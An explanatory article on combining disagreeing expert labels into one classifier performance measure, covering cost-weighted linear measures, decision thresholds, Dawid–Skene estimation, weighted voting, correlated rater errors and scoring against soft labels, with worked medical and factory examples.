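# How to combine inconsistent expert labels into one performance measure for classifiers

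## What does a performance measure assume, and why do experts label the same case differently?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as chest X-rays that show pneumonia and those that do not. Developers test a classifier by running it on cases whose classes they think they know and counting its mistakes. A performance measure summarizes those mistakes in one number, so that developers can rank classifiers and choose one.

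Often nobody can look up the right class for a test case, so developers ask experts to label the cases and use the labels as the answer key. But experts often label the same case differently. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* (2026), Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues collected three independent readings of 240 chest films from a hospital in Kenya. The readings agreed on whether a film showed infiltrates (dense patches in the lung, often a sign of infection) for only 67.9% of the films. Krupinski's *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2017) describes how researchers tried, soon after the Second World War, to find out which of four imaging techniques was best for tuberculosis screening. They could not tell, because readers disagreed so much with one another, and with their own earlier readings, that the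 variation hid any difference between the techniques.

A performance measure assumes that each test case has a true class, that the labels show this class, and that each kind of mistake has a fixed weight. Experts can disagree about which class a case belongs to or how much weight a mistake should have.

### From a table of mistakes to one number

A classifier with two classes, positive and negative, has four possible outcomes. It can label a positive case as positive (a true positive) or negative (a false negative), and it can label a negative case as negative (a true negative) or positive (a false positive). The confusion matrix is a table of how often each outcome occurs.

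*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) compares two classifiers for an invented factory that sorts electronic components into durable ones (positive) and short-lived ones (negative). The table gives each classifier's results per 100 components and the money the factory gains or loses on each component.

| | Gain per component | Classifier A | Classifier B |
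|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | $15 | 27 | 43 |
| False negatives | −$35 | 23 | 7 |
| False positives | −$335 | 15 | 18 |
| True negatives | $165 | 35 | 32 |
| Accuracy (share of labels that are right) | | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Average gain | | $3.50 | −$3.50 |

Classifier B is right more often than A and scores higher on F1 (0.77 against 0.59), a popular measure that combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of positive cases found. Yet B loses money. It finds 16 more durable components than A, each worth $50 more than a miss, for a gain of $800. But it also raises three more false alarms, each of which leaves the factory $500 worse off than a correct label would have, for a loss of $1,500.

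The average gain is a linear measure, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the entries of the confusion matrix. Accuracy is also linear, with equal weights on the two kinds of correct label. F1 is not linear, because it divides one combination of entries by another. Dyrland and colleagues argue that only linear measures are acceptable, because each decision brings its own gain or loss and the value of a batch is therefore the sum over its cases. If the loss from one false alarm depended on how many others the classifier raised, nobody could calculate the loss from a single mistake until every case had been classified. They also show that F1 ranks some pairs of classifiers in the wrong order, whatever the true gains and losses are.

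That argument assumes that the consequences of each case are independent of the others, which is sometimes false. On a ward with ten free beds, the eleventh false alarm may displace a sick patient and so do more harm than the first. A linear measure is then an approximation, but probably still a better one than a formula that wasn't derived from the consequences. Rough estimates of the values at stake seem to be good enough. Dyrland and colleagues found that even with errors of almost 20% of the largest value, a linear measure misranked fewer classifiers on average than many popular alternatives. The mix of test cases matters more than people tend to assume. *Evaluation practices and utilities* (2025), a course chapter that uses the same factory, warns developers against balancing the classes in the test set, since this replaces the real task with a different one.

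### One cost parameter and one threshold

Four prices look like four things to argue about. For the choice between classifiers there is only one. On a given test set the number of truly positive cases is fixed, so each additional true positive is one false negative fewer, and the same trade holds between true negatives and false positives. Whatever the correct labels cost or earn therefore adds the same constant to every classifier's total. What remains is the extra cost of a false positive over a true negative, and the extra cost of a false negative over a true positive. Dividing both by their sum changes the unit and leaves the ranking alone. Writing C for the cost of each outcome, this gives the cost parameter

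c = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP),

and each classifier's score becomes

c × (false positives) + (1 − c) × (false negatives),

where lower is better. So c is the cost of a false positive when the costs of the two mistakes are scaled to sum to 1. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove the equivalence as a lemma. It lies strictly between 0 and 1 as long as a wrong label always costs more than the right one. When that condition fails for one of the classes, the best policy is to give every case the same label, as Elkan pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

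In the factory the two extra costs are $500 and $50, so c = 500/550, or about 0.91. Classifier A scores 15.7 and B scores 17.0, so A is ahead, as it was in the accounts. At c = 0.5, where the measure ranks classifiers as accuracy does, B is ahead. The order flips at c = 16/19, or about 0.84. Dyrland and colleagues also retell the story with two types of tumour instead of components and months of remaining life instead of dollars. They get the new values by adding 335 to every entry, so c stays the same, and classifier A gives patients an average of seven more months than B.

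A dataset of German loan applicants shows how little the other parameters matter for this purpose. Its cost matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to a correct decision. Elkan objected that a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whether or not the applicant would have defaulted, so both refusals should have the same cost, and the profit on a good loan should appear as a gain of 1. He is right, and the original matrix gives wrong totals when one batch of applicants contains more defaulters than another. But with "defaulter" as the positive class, both matrices give c = 1/6, so they rank any two classifiers on the same applicants in the same order.

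The same number also settles how to label a single case. Let q(x) be the posterior probability of case x, meaning the probability that x is truly positive given everything the decision maker can observe about it. Then:

- A positive label has expected cost c(1 − q(x)), and a negative label has expected cost (1 − c)q(x).
- The positive label is no more costly when c − cq(x) ≤ q(x) − cq(x), which is to say when q(x) ≥ c.

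An optimal decision maker therefore labels a case positive exactly when its probability of being positive reaches the threshold c. (At equality the two labels are equally good, and the convention is to call the case positive.) In Laidlaw and Russell's example, an emergency-room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A doctor with c = 0.1 thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and treats when the chance of a heart attack is at least 10%. It can thus be rational to act as if the less probable class were the true one. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

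*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that the threshold computed from the costs is optimal only if the classifier is calibrated. For example, of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% must be positive. The rule presumably also requires calibrated probabilities when people apply it.

A positive label from an expert who follows the rule means that q(x) is at or above c. The label depends on both the expert's belief about the case and their view of how bad each kind of error would be, and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell how much each contributed.

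### Four reasons for different labels

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites Sandri and colleagues, who attribute disagreement between annotators to sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, name insufficient information, insufficient expertise, human error and subjectivity. Neither list has a separate category for differing costs of error, which fall under "subjectivity" along with disagreements about what a word means. This is a problem for anyone combining labels, because the two call for different remedies. A more useful division separates slips, differences in information or skill, differences in costs of error, and categories with no settled meaning.

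Slips are the easiest cause of disagreement to recognise, because a person who slips will disagree with themselves. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022), in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, asked six radiologists to label 100 chest films and then label them again at least three weeks later. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the radiologists' agreement with their own earlier labels ranged from 0.26 to 1, depending on the reader and the finding. At 0.26, the reader gave the same answer on only 63 of the 100 films. Carelessness doesn't explain all of this, because a tiny change of impression can flip the label when a film's probability lies close to the reader's threshold. Still, if slips explain all the disagreement, each case has a hidden true label, the one an attentive expert would have given, and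 a good way of combining the labels recovers it.

Experts may also know different things. Krupinski describes radiologists who move to Arizona, where a fungal infection called Valley Fever leaves white spots on the lungs that look like cancer. At first they call nearly everything cancer, but after some months they learn to tell the two apart. In the study by Li and colleagues, radiologists with one or two years of experience used the vague label "decreased translucency" on 31 to 51 films and "infectious infiltrate" on two at most. Those with more than ten years of experience never used the first label and used the second on 13 to 30 films. Such cases still have a correct answer, but a majority vote is a poor way to find it, because one reader who has seen the patient's film from last year may be right when five who have not are wrong. The correct way to combine the labels is to use the probability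 that someone with all the experts' information and the skill to use it would reach.

When experts disagree because they weigh the possible errors differently, it no longer helps to assume a hidden correct answer. Krupinski explains that radiologists reading chest CT scans hesitate to report very small nodules, because a biopsy of one is difficult and can puncture the lung. Radiologists reading mammograms report small lesions readily, because a biopsy there is easier and safer. Each threshold makes sense for its task. Two radiologists doing the same task can differ in the same way if one is more worried about missing a cancer and the other about an unnecessary biopsy. If a later test showed that the patient had cancer, it would not prove the radiologist with the lower threshold right and the other wrong, since both knew the odds and chose sensibly given what they feared more. A "correct"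 combination of their labels can therefore only mean a defensible compromise between how they weigh the two errors.

It is hard to say how much real disagreement comes from how experts weigh different errors. In the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study of CT screening, individual radiologists' false-positive rates ranged from 4 to 69 percent, according to Health Imaging's *NLST false-positive rate ranged from 4 to 69 percent*. Widely different thresholds would explain this range, but the radiologists read different patients' scans and surely differed in skill as well. Sylolypavan and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 cases on a five-point severity scale, and the researchers trained a separate classifier on each consultant's grades. They then tested all eleven classifiers on 2,600 records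 from another source, half from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and half from patients who died within the hour. Some classifiers were much more likely than others to put a patient in the grade that counted as fit for discharge. Differing views on the risk of early discharge would produce this pattern, but so would differing ideas of what the mildest grade means, and the study cannot separate the two.

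The remaining source of disagreement is that the category itself may have no settled meaning. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "Berlin decided". An annotator can defend labelling Berlin as either a place or an organisation until the instructions cover cases where a city's name stands for a government. In the study by Li and colleagues, one experienced radiologist marked 50 films with "atelectasis" (partial collapse of the lung), while the other five marked between 9 and 25. The guidelines did not specify whether two different forms of the condition both counted. Sylolypavan and colleagues point to disputes over the definition of sepsis, a leading cause of death in intensive care. No way of combining labels can be correct in such cases until someone settles the definition. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) therefore recommends better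 instructions and a better set of labels for these cases, and reserves retraining and filtering of annotators for plain errors. If nobody is entitled to settle the definition, the honest course is to preserve the disagreement by recording how many experts chose each class.

Most sets of labels contain several of these at once, and asking the annotators helps to sort them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed their own disagreements and identified the causes. At first they gave exactly the same answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted them all as correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, meaning that the annotators still disagreed but granted that the other reading was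 valid.

### Three clinicians who agree on every probability

A hypothetical example isolates the effect of differing costs. Three clinicians read the same chest films. They make no mistakes in labeling, mean the same thing by "positive", and agree on the probability of disease in every film. They differ only in their cost parameters, which are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The clinician at 0.1 considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the clinician at 0.2 considers it four times as bad. The clinician at 0.6 considers a false alarm one and a half times as bad as a miss, perhaps because a positive label sends frail patients to a risky biopsy.

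If a film has q = 0.15, only the clinician with a threshold of 0.1 labels it positive. If it has q = 0.4, the clinicians with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 label it positive and the one with a threshold of 0.6 labels it negative. All three agree only when the probability is below 0.1 or at least 0.6. None of them is making a mistake, since each chooses the label with the lowest expected loss, given how bad they consider each kind of error. A sharper scan might move more films out of the disputed range, but more labels from the same three people would not.

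Suppose the hospital is choosing between two classifiers, and follow-up tests have revealed every patient's true class. On 100 films, the first classifier misses 2 sick patients and raises 20 false alarms, while the second misses 6 and raises 5. By the formula above, the clinician at 0.1 scores them 3.8 and 5.9 and prefers the first. The clinician at 0.2 also prefers the first, but only narrowly, at 5.6 against 5.8. The clinician at 0.6 scores them 12.8 and 5.4 and strongly prefers the second. The true classes alone therefore don't determine which classifier is better for the hospital.

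The hospital could try to infer each clinician's c from their labels and then look for a fair way to combine the three thresholds into one. But this assumes the clinicians are the right people to ask. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that choosing metrics and thresholds involves trade-offs between values, and that everyone a system affects has a claim to be heard on them, including people who never label anything. Here that includes the patients, who undergo the needless biopsies and live with the missed diagnoses. The hospital therefore still has to settle whose weighing of these two harms it should use to score a classifier.

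## Can disagreement be removed by estimating one true label for each case?

The oldest way to combine conflicting labels assumes that each case has one true class and that each expert reports it with some chance of error. Statistical methods can then estimate the true class from the reports, much as averaging several thermometer readings gives a better temperature than one reading. If this works, developers can score classifiers against the estimated labels and ignore the disagreement.

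### Counting votes and weighing them

In 1785 Condorcet showed why a majority can be more reliable than its members. Suppose three experts label a case independently and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. As more such experts are added, this figure approaches 100%. Condorcet's jury theorem requires that the experts are right more than half the time and that their errors are independent.

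A simple majority vote wastes information when some experts are more accurate than others. Nitzan and Paroush found the best rule in 1982, as Berend and Kontorovich recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). An expert who is right with probability p gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)), and the label with the larger total weight wins. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, each vote multiplies the odds of the class it supports by p/(1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. An expert who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. Four experts at 60% together multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, so the expert at 90% outweighs them, and it takes six to outweigh that expert. In a panel of one expert at 90% and four at 60%, a simple majority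 is right 78.6% of the time, while the weighted rule follows the best expert and is right 90% of the time.

The rule requires known accuracies, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, prove that the average loss from using estimates is small as long as they are not systematically too high or too low. A particular set of bad estimates can still lower accuracy considerably. In one of their examples, three sources have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, but the decision maker estimates them as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. With the true values, the rule follows the third source and is right 90% of the time. With the estimates, any two sources that agree outvote the other one, and accuracy falls to 79.2%.

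### Estimating the labels and the experts together

It seems impossible to measure an expert's accuracy without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene found a way in 1979, in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm*. Their method estimates a confusion matrix for each expert against the hidden true labels. With two classes, this comes down to the expert's sensitivity (the share of truly positive cases they call positive) and specificity (the share of truly negative cases they call negative). The two-class version runs as follows:

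1. Give each case a provisional probability μ of being positive, equal to the share of experts who called it positive.
2. Grade the experts as if these probabilities were correct. An expert's sensitivity is the sum of μ over the cases they called positive, divided by the sum of μ over all cases. Their specificity is the same calculation with 1 − μ and negative calls. The average of μ gives p, the share of positive cases.
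3. Use the grades to update each case by Bayes' rule: μ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Here a is the probability of the experts' votes if the case is positive, found by multiplying together each expert's probability of voting as they did, and b is the same for a negative case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round either raises the probability of the observed labels under the model or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure converges. It can converge to a solution that is only locally optimal, so users often run it from several starting points.

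In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) extended the method to train a classifier at the same time. They retrained the classifier on the latest values of μ in step 2, and replaced the overall share p with the classifier's probability for the case in step 3. A region of an image that looks malignant to the classifier then needs fewer votes to count as malignant. They also showed that the log-odds of a case being positive equal the classifier's score plus a constant and a weighted sum of the votes. Each expert's weight is the log-odds of their sensitivity plus the log-odds of their specificity. These are in effect Nitzan and Paroush's weights, but they are estimated without knowing the true labels.

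Their largest medical test used 2,115 regions from mammograms, 497 of them malignant according to biopsies. They simulated five radiologists, two good (sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80) and three novices (0.55 to 0.60). If the two good radiologists call a region malignant and the three novices call it benign, a majority vote gives "benign". Step 3 with the radiologists' true error rates instead gives a 91% probability of malignancy, even without the classifier's analysis of the image.

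The table shows the AUC of the resulting classifiers, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one.

| | Trained on biopsy results | Trained by joint estimation | Trained on majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 2 good radiologists and 3 novices (simulated) | 0.915 | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| Mammograms, 1 good radiologist and 7 novices (simulated) | 0.915 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
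| Breast MRI, 4 real radiologists | 0.909 | 0.879 | 0.828 |

Joint estimation also beat the two-stage approach of estimating the labels first and then training on them (0.905 against 0.884). But the simulated radiologists erred in the way the model assumes, so the mammogram results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. The MRI test is more informative, though it had only 75 lesions. In that test, the estimated labels had an AUC of 0.944, hardly better than the 0.937 for majority labels. In footnotes, Raykar and colleagues concede that neither main assumption is quite true, because some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion and nearly all of them get the obvious advanced cancers right.

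Later work has mostly relaxed these assumptions and kept the basic design. The GLAD model adds a difficulty for each case. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of GLAD to combine 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers on flaws in a collection of skin images. Three dermatologists then checked a sample. Their majority agreed with the crowd's labels on 96% of images for both irrelevant pictures and duplicates, but on only 67% for wrong diagnoses. *AGORA* (2026) addresses ratings of quality, where the hidden quantity is continuous, so Dawid and Skene's classes do not fit. Their method is still used, now often to combine the verdicts of language models that grade other systems' answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the uncertainty in its estimated labels to flag the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

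### What imperfect labels do to a score

Even good estimated labels contain errors, which distort classifiers' scores. Suppose that, in a task with two classes, a classifier is right on 95% of cases and the labels are right on 90%, with independent errors. The two agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so the classifier appears to be 86% accurate. A second classifier that reproduces the labels exactly, errors included, is only 90% accurate but appears perfect, so the test ranks it above the first.

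Independent errors are less harmful. They shrink the measured differences in accuracy between classifiers but don't change their ranking, and they can be corrected for if the labels' accuracy is known. For example, if the labels are 90% accurate and a classifier agrees with 86% of them, its true accuracy is (0.86 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.95.

This reassurance holds only when both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose the labels are wrong on a share e of the positive cases and the same share of the negative ones. Scoring classifiers by c × (false positives) + (1 − c) × (false negatives) against these labels ranks them, on average, as

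(c − e) × (false positives) + (1 − c − e) × (false negatives)

would against the true classes. With e = 0.1, a cost parameter of 0.2 works like one of 0.125, and at c = 0.1 false alarms cost nothing at all. The reason is that some correct negative calls now count as misses, which are expensive, so the test rewards calling more cases positive. This can change the winner. Between the hospital's two classifiers, with 2 misses and 20 false alarms against 6 and 5, a clinician with c = 0.25 should prefer the second (5.75 against 6.5), but labels that are 90% accurate would on average favour the first.

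In practice, an answer key is sometimes partly copied from one of the sets of labels it is used to score. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in text. Two annotators labelled each text independently. When they disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept the first annotator's labels 98.7% of the time. Against the resulting answer key, the first set of labels had an F1 score of 91.62 and the second 88.79. Against a new set of expert labels for the same texts, the scores were 86.67 and 86.79, so the first set's lead of almost three points came from the answer key. The study compared human labels, so the size of the effect for classifiers is unknown, but a classifier trained on the first annotator's labels would presumably benefit too.

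### Scoring a classifier that is better than its raters

If the experts are less accurate than the classifier, agreement with them is a poor measure of its quality. *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings* (Lehner, 2015) shows how to estimate the classifier's accuracy even then. In its worked example, four raters sort ten cases into four categories.

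The first step is to infer the raters' accuracy from how often they agree. If each rater is right with probability P and otherwise picks one of the N − 1 wrong categories at random, two raters agree with probability P² + (1 − P)²/(N − 1). In the example, 20 of 60 pairs agree, which gives P = 0.5. The second step corrects the frequency of each category for these errors, which raises category A from 27.5% of the ratings to an estimated true share of 32.5%. The third step applies Bayes' rule to each case. If a case has three votes for C and one for D, the probability that C is the true label is 86%.

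The last step compares the classifier's answers with the most probable category for each case. Simply averaging the probabilities of the classifier's answers gives 0.466, which is too low, because an answer from a good classifier is itself evidence about the case. Lehner therefore groups cases whose top category has a similar probability g, records the share A on which the classifier picks that category, and computes

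accuracy = ((N − 1)A + g − 1) / (Ng − 1).

For two categories, this is the correction used above, with g as the accuracy of the labels. The classifier's estimated accuracy is 0.731, well above the raters' 0.5, but ten cases are far too few to make this estimate reliable. In simulations with five categories and three raters who were 60% accurate, 200 cases were enough to keep the estimates consistently within 0.1 of the true values.

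The method assumes that raters err independently and are about equally accurate, and that cases are about equally hard. When Lehner simulated violations of these assumptions, raters agreed more often than their accuracy warranted. The method then overestimated the raters' accuracy and underestimated that of good classifiers. With raters who were 40% accurate, it estimated a 90% accurate classifier at around 60%.

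### When experts make the same mistakes

Every method so far treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, which fails if experts share their errors. On a panel of one local radiologist and three who had just moved to Arizona, the newcomers would agree on the wrong label, cancer, for most cases of Valley Fever. Dawid and Skene's algorithm would classify these cases as cancer and lower its estimate of the local radiologist's sensitivity.

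Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the accuracy of a majority vote. Nine language models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was 72% accurate, compared with the 94% expected if their errors had been independent, given each model's error rates and the difficulty of the items. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors. Kohli calculates that the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, using the formula 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), where 0.391 is the average correlation between the models' errors. Dawid and Skene's algorithm was slightly less accurate than a plain majority on this dataset (70.7% against 72%) and slightly more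 accurate on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

People did better in this study, but their labels still did not meet the assumption. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This may overestimate the worth of an expert panel, since the people who set the answer key were the same people whose labels Kohli sampled. An answer key built from few labels makes such estimates too low, because an error in the key counts against every judge at once. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the estimated worth of one panel of 32 models fell from 6.46 to 4.36 when the researchers built the answer key from 5 human labels per item instead of 100.

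### How much depends on one expert

A developer who cannot test these assumptions can at least remove one expert at a time and see whether the result changes. Recent checks of this kind give mixed results.

In *ClinicalBench* (2026), three raters, including the study's lead author, marked answers to 50 questions about hospital records. By majority vote, a new version of the system scored 24.0 percentage points higher than the old one. The gain was still 22.0 points without the lead author's ratings, when an answer counted only if both outside raters accepted it. But it was 30.0 points based on one outside rater alone and 2.0 based on the other. Gröger and colleagues compared four methods for finding wrong diagnoses, and the same method came first whichever of the three dermatologists they removed. However, its AUC with all three was only 0.558. When the researchers resampled both dermatologists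 and images, the 95% interval was 0.435 to 0.672, so the method may be no better than chance.

Whole rankings tend to be more stable than their top places, which matters if the aim is to choose a winner. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality. Removing one expert produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.953 with the full ranking, but on average about three of the top ten places went to different items. Asking the experts to compare items in pairs reduced this to between one and two. *ERASCORE* (2026) ranked 30 automatic measures of how well software removes objects from photographs. Four people ranked 355 of its 808 samples, and replacing their average with one person's ranking on those samples barely changed the order of the measures. By contrast, *ASSERT* (2026) had three language models each grade the same three AI systems and found no ranking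 that held for all three graders.

A ranking that passes the check can still be wrong, because the remaining experts may share the removed expert's errors. *SALUS* (2026) audited a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. If the benchmark's hidden test set had no label flaws, the ranking of systems on it should have had a correlation of about 0.41 with their ranking on the public set. The actual correlation was 0.664, which suggests that both sets contain the same flaws.

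### When no expert has made a mistake

Suppose the three clinicians with cost parameters of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, who agree on every probability, label 1,000 films. In 400 the probability is below 0.1, in 200 it is between 0.1 and 0.2, in 200 between 0.2 and 0.6, and in 200 it is at least 0.6. Dawid and Skene's algorithm then arrives at these estimates:

| Clinician's cost parameter | Films labelled positive | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
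|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 400 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 50% | 100% |

The algorithm estimates that the middle clinician makes no errors, the first raises too many false alarms and the third misses half the cases of disease. It treats a difference in how the clinicians weigh false alarms against missed disease as a difference in reliability. More films would not correct this, and the problem can't be detected from the labels because they fit the model perfectly. Among the 400 films that the algorithm classifies as positive, only the third clinician's labels vary, and among the other 600 only the first clinician's do. The labels are therefore independent within each estimated class, as the model requires.

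The estimated labels are not the true classes either. If the average probabilities of disease in the four groups are 5%, 15%, 40% and 80%, follow-up tests would find disease in about 290 patients, while the algorithm counts 400. The clinician estimated to be infallible would have labelled 160 healthy patients positive and 50 sick ones negative, which is reasonable for someone who labels a patient positive when the probability of disease is above 0.2.

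The estimated label here is the majority label, which follows the middle clinician's threshold, so by using it the hospital unknowingly chooses a cost parameter of 0.2. A classifier that copies the middle clinician gets a perfect score whatever value of c the hospital puts into its measure, while one that suits the clinician whose threshold is 0.6 appears to miss 200 patients.

Methods that correct for "bias" make the same assumption more explicitly. Endriss and Fernández, in *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources*, propose rules that give less weight to a label the more often an annotator uses it. One of these rules would give the clinician at 0.1, who calls 60% of the films positive, a weight of 0.4 for positive labels and 0.6 for negative ones. This is sensible if an annotator clicks "positive" out of habit, but it discounts the considered judgment of a clinician who is worried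 about missed disease.

A case with no single right answer also has no hidden true label to estimate. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication specialists each made 1,050 judgments about empathy in conversations. They mostly agreed, but the paper considers their remaining disagreements reasonable and rejects scoring a model as if the experts' labels were the truth. Instead, it compares the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another.

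A model that assumes one hidden true label for each case cannot represent reasonable disagreement. If ten experts are each 90% accurate and split six to four, Bayes' rule with even prior odds gives the majority's answer odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. The case enters the test set as nearly certain even though the experts were almost evenly divided, unless the developers keep the six-to-four split itself as the label.

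## How should a classifier be scored when the labels stay divided?

Developers who keep a six-to-four split can still compute a single score in either of two ways. They can combine the experts' labels into one answer key and score the classifier against it, or score the classifier against each expert's labels and then combine the scores. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, call these methods "combine & score" and "score & combine". They tried both on ten classifiers from a competition, using the classifiers' own outputs as the labels, and compared the results with the classifiers' scores on expert labels. Averaging scores over many answer keys, each drawn at random from the ten sets of outputs, typically worked as well as estimating a hidden true label and significantly better than scoring against the majority vote.

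### The same classifier at 100% and at 60%

Suppose ten experts label the same 100 cases and split six to four on every one, and a classifier gives each case the majority's label. The classifier scores 100% against a majority-vote answer key but averages 60% against the individual experts, because it agrees with 600 of their 1,000 labels.

No other classifier could score higher by the second route. A classifier has to give each case one label. If a share s of the experts call the case positive, a positive label agrees with s of them and a negative label with 1 − s, so the classifier can score at most the larger of the two on that case. The average of these maximums over the test set is the ceiling on agreement, which better training can't raise because it depends only on the experts' labels. The ceiling is 60% in this example, and it would be 80% if the experts were unanimous on half of the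 cases.

Scoring against the majority label and averaging scores over the experts can also rank classifiers differently. Suppose ten experts are unanimous on 50 cases and split six to four on the other 50. Classifier A disagrees with the majority on 10 of the split cases, and classifier B disagrees with it on 6 of the unanimous ones. Against the majority label, A scores 90% and B scores 94%. Averaged over the experts, A scores 78% and B scores 74%, because A's answers on those 10 cases still match four experts each, while B's answers on its 6 match none. Developers should prefer averaging if they think a label that no expert chose is a worse mistake than one that four in ten chose.

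An average can still hide differences between experts. If a classifier always matches the majority label, and six of ten experts chose that label in each case, its average agreement is 60%. If the same four experts are in the minority every time, the classifier always agrees with the other six and never with those four. If the minority changes from case to case, the classifier may agree with each expert 60% of the time. It therefore makes sense to look at the classifier's score against each expert before averaging.

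### Scoring against the split itself

A soft label is the share of experts who chose each class, such as 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative. Developers can compare it with the probabilities that a classifier outputs, before anyone turns those into a decision. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) made the case for moving beyond accuracy in this way and lists several measures that researchers had proposed, among them cross-entropy. An alternative is the Manhattan distance, which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses. If s_k is the share of experts who chose class k, and p_k is the classifier's probability for it, the two scores for a case are

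cross-entropy = −Σ s_k log p_k

Manhattan distance = Σ |p_k − s_k|,

where the sums run over the classes and lower is better. The table shows both for a case that 60% of the experts call positive, using natural logarithms.

| Classifier's probability of "positive" | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.80 |

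Cross-entropy penalizes certainty much more heavily. It also gives a perfect match a score above zero whenever the experts disagree. Subtracting that minimum score gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) notes that the two measures differ only by the entropy of the human labels (a measure of how divided they are), so they rank classifiers the same way on the same cases.

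*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. The organisers dropped cross-entropy because earlier work had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For example, a classifier that exactly matches an even split between two classes scores 0.69, which is worse than the 0.51 of a classifier that gives only 60% to a class every expert chose. This makes scores hard to compare between datasets, but it can't affect a ranking on one test set, because the experts' disagreement adds the same amount to every classifier's score.

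Manhattan distance can reward false certainty, which does affect rankings. Suppose 60% of all experts would call a case positive, but only one has labelled it. A classifier that answers 60% has an expected distance of 0.96 from that expert's label, while one that answers 100% has an expected distance of 0.80 and so scores better. The problem fades as the number of labels per case grows, and cross-entropy doesn't have it.

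For ratings on an ordered scale, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the classifier's probability would have to move to match the experts' ratings. If every expert gives a 5 out of 6, a classifier certain of a 4 is at distance 1 and one certain of a 1 is at distance 4, though the Manhattan distance is the same for both.

The competition also had a second track, in which systems had to predict each annotator's own label. The same four teams led both tracks in the same order, and the top three derived their soft labels from their predictions for individual annotators. But predicting individual labels was sometimes much harder. On a dataset of possibly ironic replies, with 506 annotators, seven systems were significantly better at predicting soft labels than a baseline that always gave the same answer, but only one beat the baseline at predicting each annotator's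 label.

A soft label from a handful of people is a rough estimate. With five labels per case, a true share of 60% shows up as 40% or 80% about half the time. A classifier therefore shouldn't be expected to reach a distance of zero from the soft labels, and a sensible benchmark is the distance between two groups of people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports this comparison, using half the Manhattan distance. With detailed categories, a group of language models was 0.49 from the human labels, and two groups of humans were 0.45 from each other, so the models look nearly as good as people. With broad categories, the distances were 0.32 and 0.19, a much clearer gap.

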